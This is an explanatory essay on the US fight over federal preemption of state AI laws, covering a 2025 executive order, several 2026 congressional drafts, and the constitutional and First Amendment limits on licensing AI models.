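President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, seeking a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of different rules in each state. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because the Constitution gives that power to federal statutes and regulations issued under them. So Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

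Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tied broadband funds to a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in June 2025. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new preemption language that November, shortly before the order.

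The June 2026 draft was narrower. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office expected it to displace a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, and to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The draft would have left state laws on companion chatbots in force, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

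Critics remained dissatisfied with the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law. In the July FRONTIER bill, Obernolte and Trahan limited the override to laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

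The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state. If one state required changes to training, its legislature would in effect decide for the whole country. The argument is much weaker for rules requiring reports and published frameworks, since a company can send the same document to several regulators. Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has passed nothing comparable and may not update a law once it does. A three-year limit, as in the June draft, would reduce that risk, but AI can change a lot in three years.

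Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill reopened the dispute. After safety advocates objected in October, the company said the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Legal limits on licensing models

The President cannot create an AI licensing system without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Requiring a license for every frontier model would very likely need such authorization, and general language in an old trade or security law might not be enough. In August, senators asked the administration which legal authorities it planned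 to use to restrict access to models, and how those restrictions would fit with the June order's disclaimer of licensing (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

The MONITOR Act would put the approval requirement in a statute, which would settle the question of authority but not the question of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone may speak or publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required that officials decide within a short, fixed time, that a judge review the decision quickly, and that the government bear the burden of proof.

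Whether those rules apply depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech. The nearest precedents concern computer code. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that code can be speech but allowed the government to regulate what the program does.

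Developers of open models have a serious argument that publishing a model's weights is speech, because it resembles publishing code. But people read source code to learn from it, and hardly anyone reads billions of weights. Selling access to a hosted model looks more like an ordinary service, although customers could claim a right to receive the model's answers. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and whether such output is speech remains an open question.

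A law that requires testing whether a model can break into computers is much safer legally than one that requires testing what it writes about politics. The government can justify the hacking test by the damage hacking does, without regard to any opinion. Judging political answers would mean regulating content, which courts seldom allow. A careful licensing law would therefore list the dangerous abilities it covers, set a deadline for each decision and give developers a quick appeal. These protections would also help prevent favoritism, even if a court decided that models are not speech.

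### The case against new law

The trade group NetChoice opposes the June draft because of its audits. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, warned that the auditing and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs’ trade secrets and private records." The concern is reasonable, since an auditor who examines several rival companies learns a lot about each. The July FRONTIER bill addresses it by directing the Commerce Department to set rules for protecting trade secrets and submitting reports securely. Those rules would reduce the risk of leaks, but the collected reports would still attract spies, as Gold Eagle's store of software flaws might.

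The White House has been skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). As in the June order, it worries that America will lose its lead in AI. On this view, delays and paperwork help China, whose companies could still publish their models without an American license. This argument is strongest against a slow approval process and much weaker against a duty to report serious jailbreaks, since reporting costs a company little and does not delay a launch.

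Some people who want strong regulation also oppose particular bills. Hashim warned that Anthropic's draft could use up a rare opportunity and forestall stronger rules later. That danger is greatest if a weak federal law also overrides state laws, because states could not add what Congress left out.
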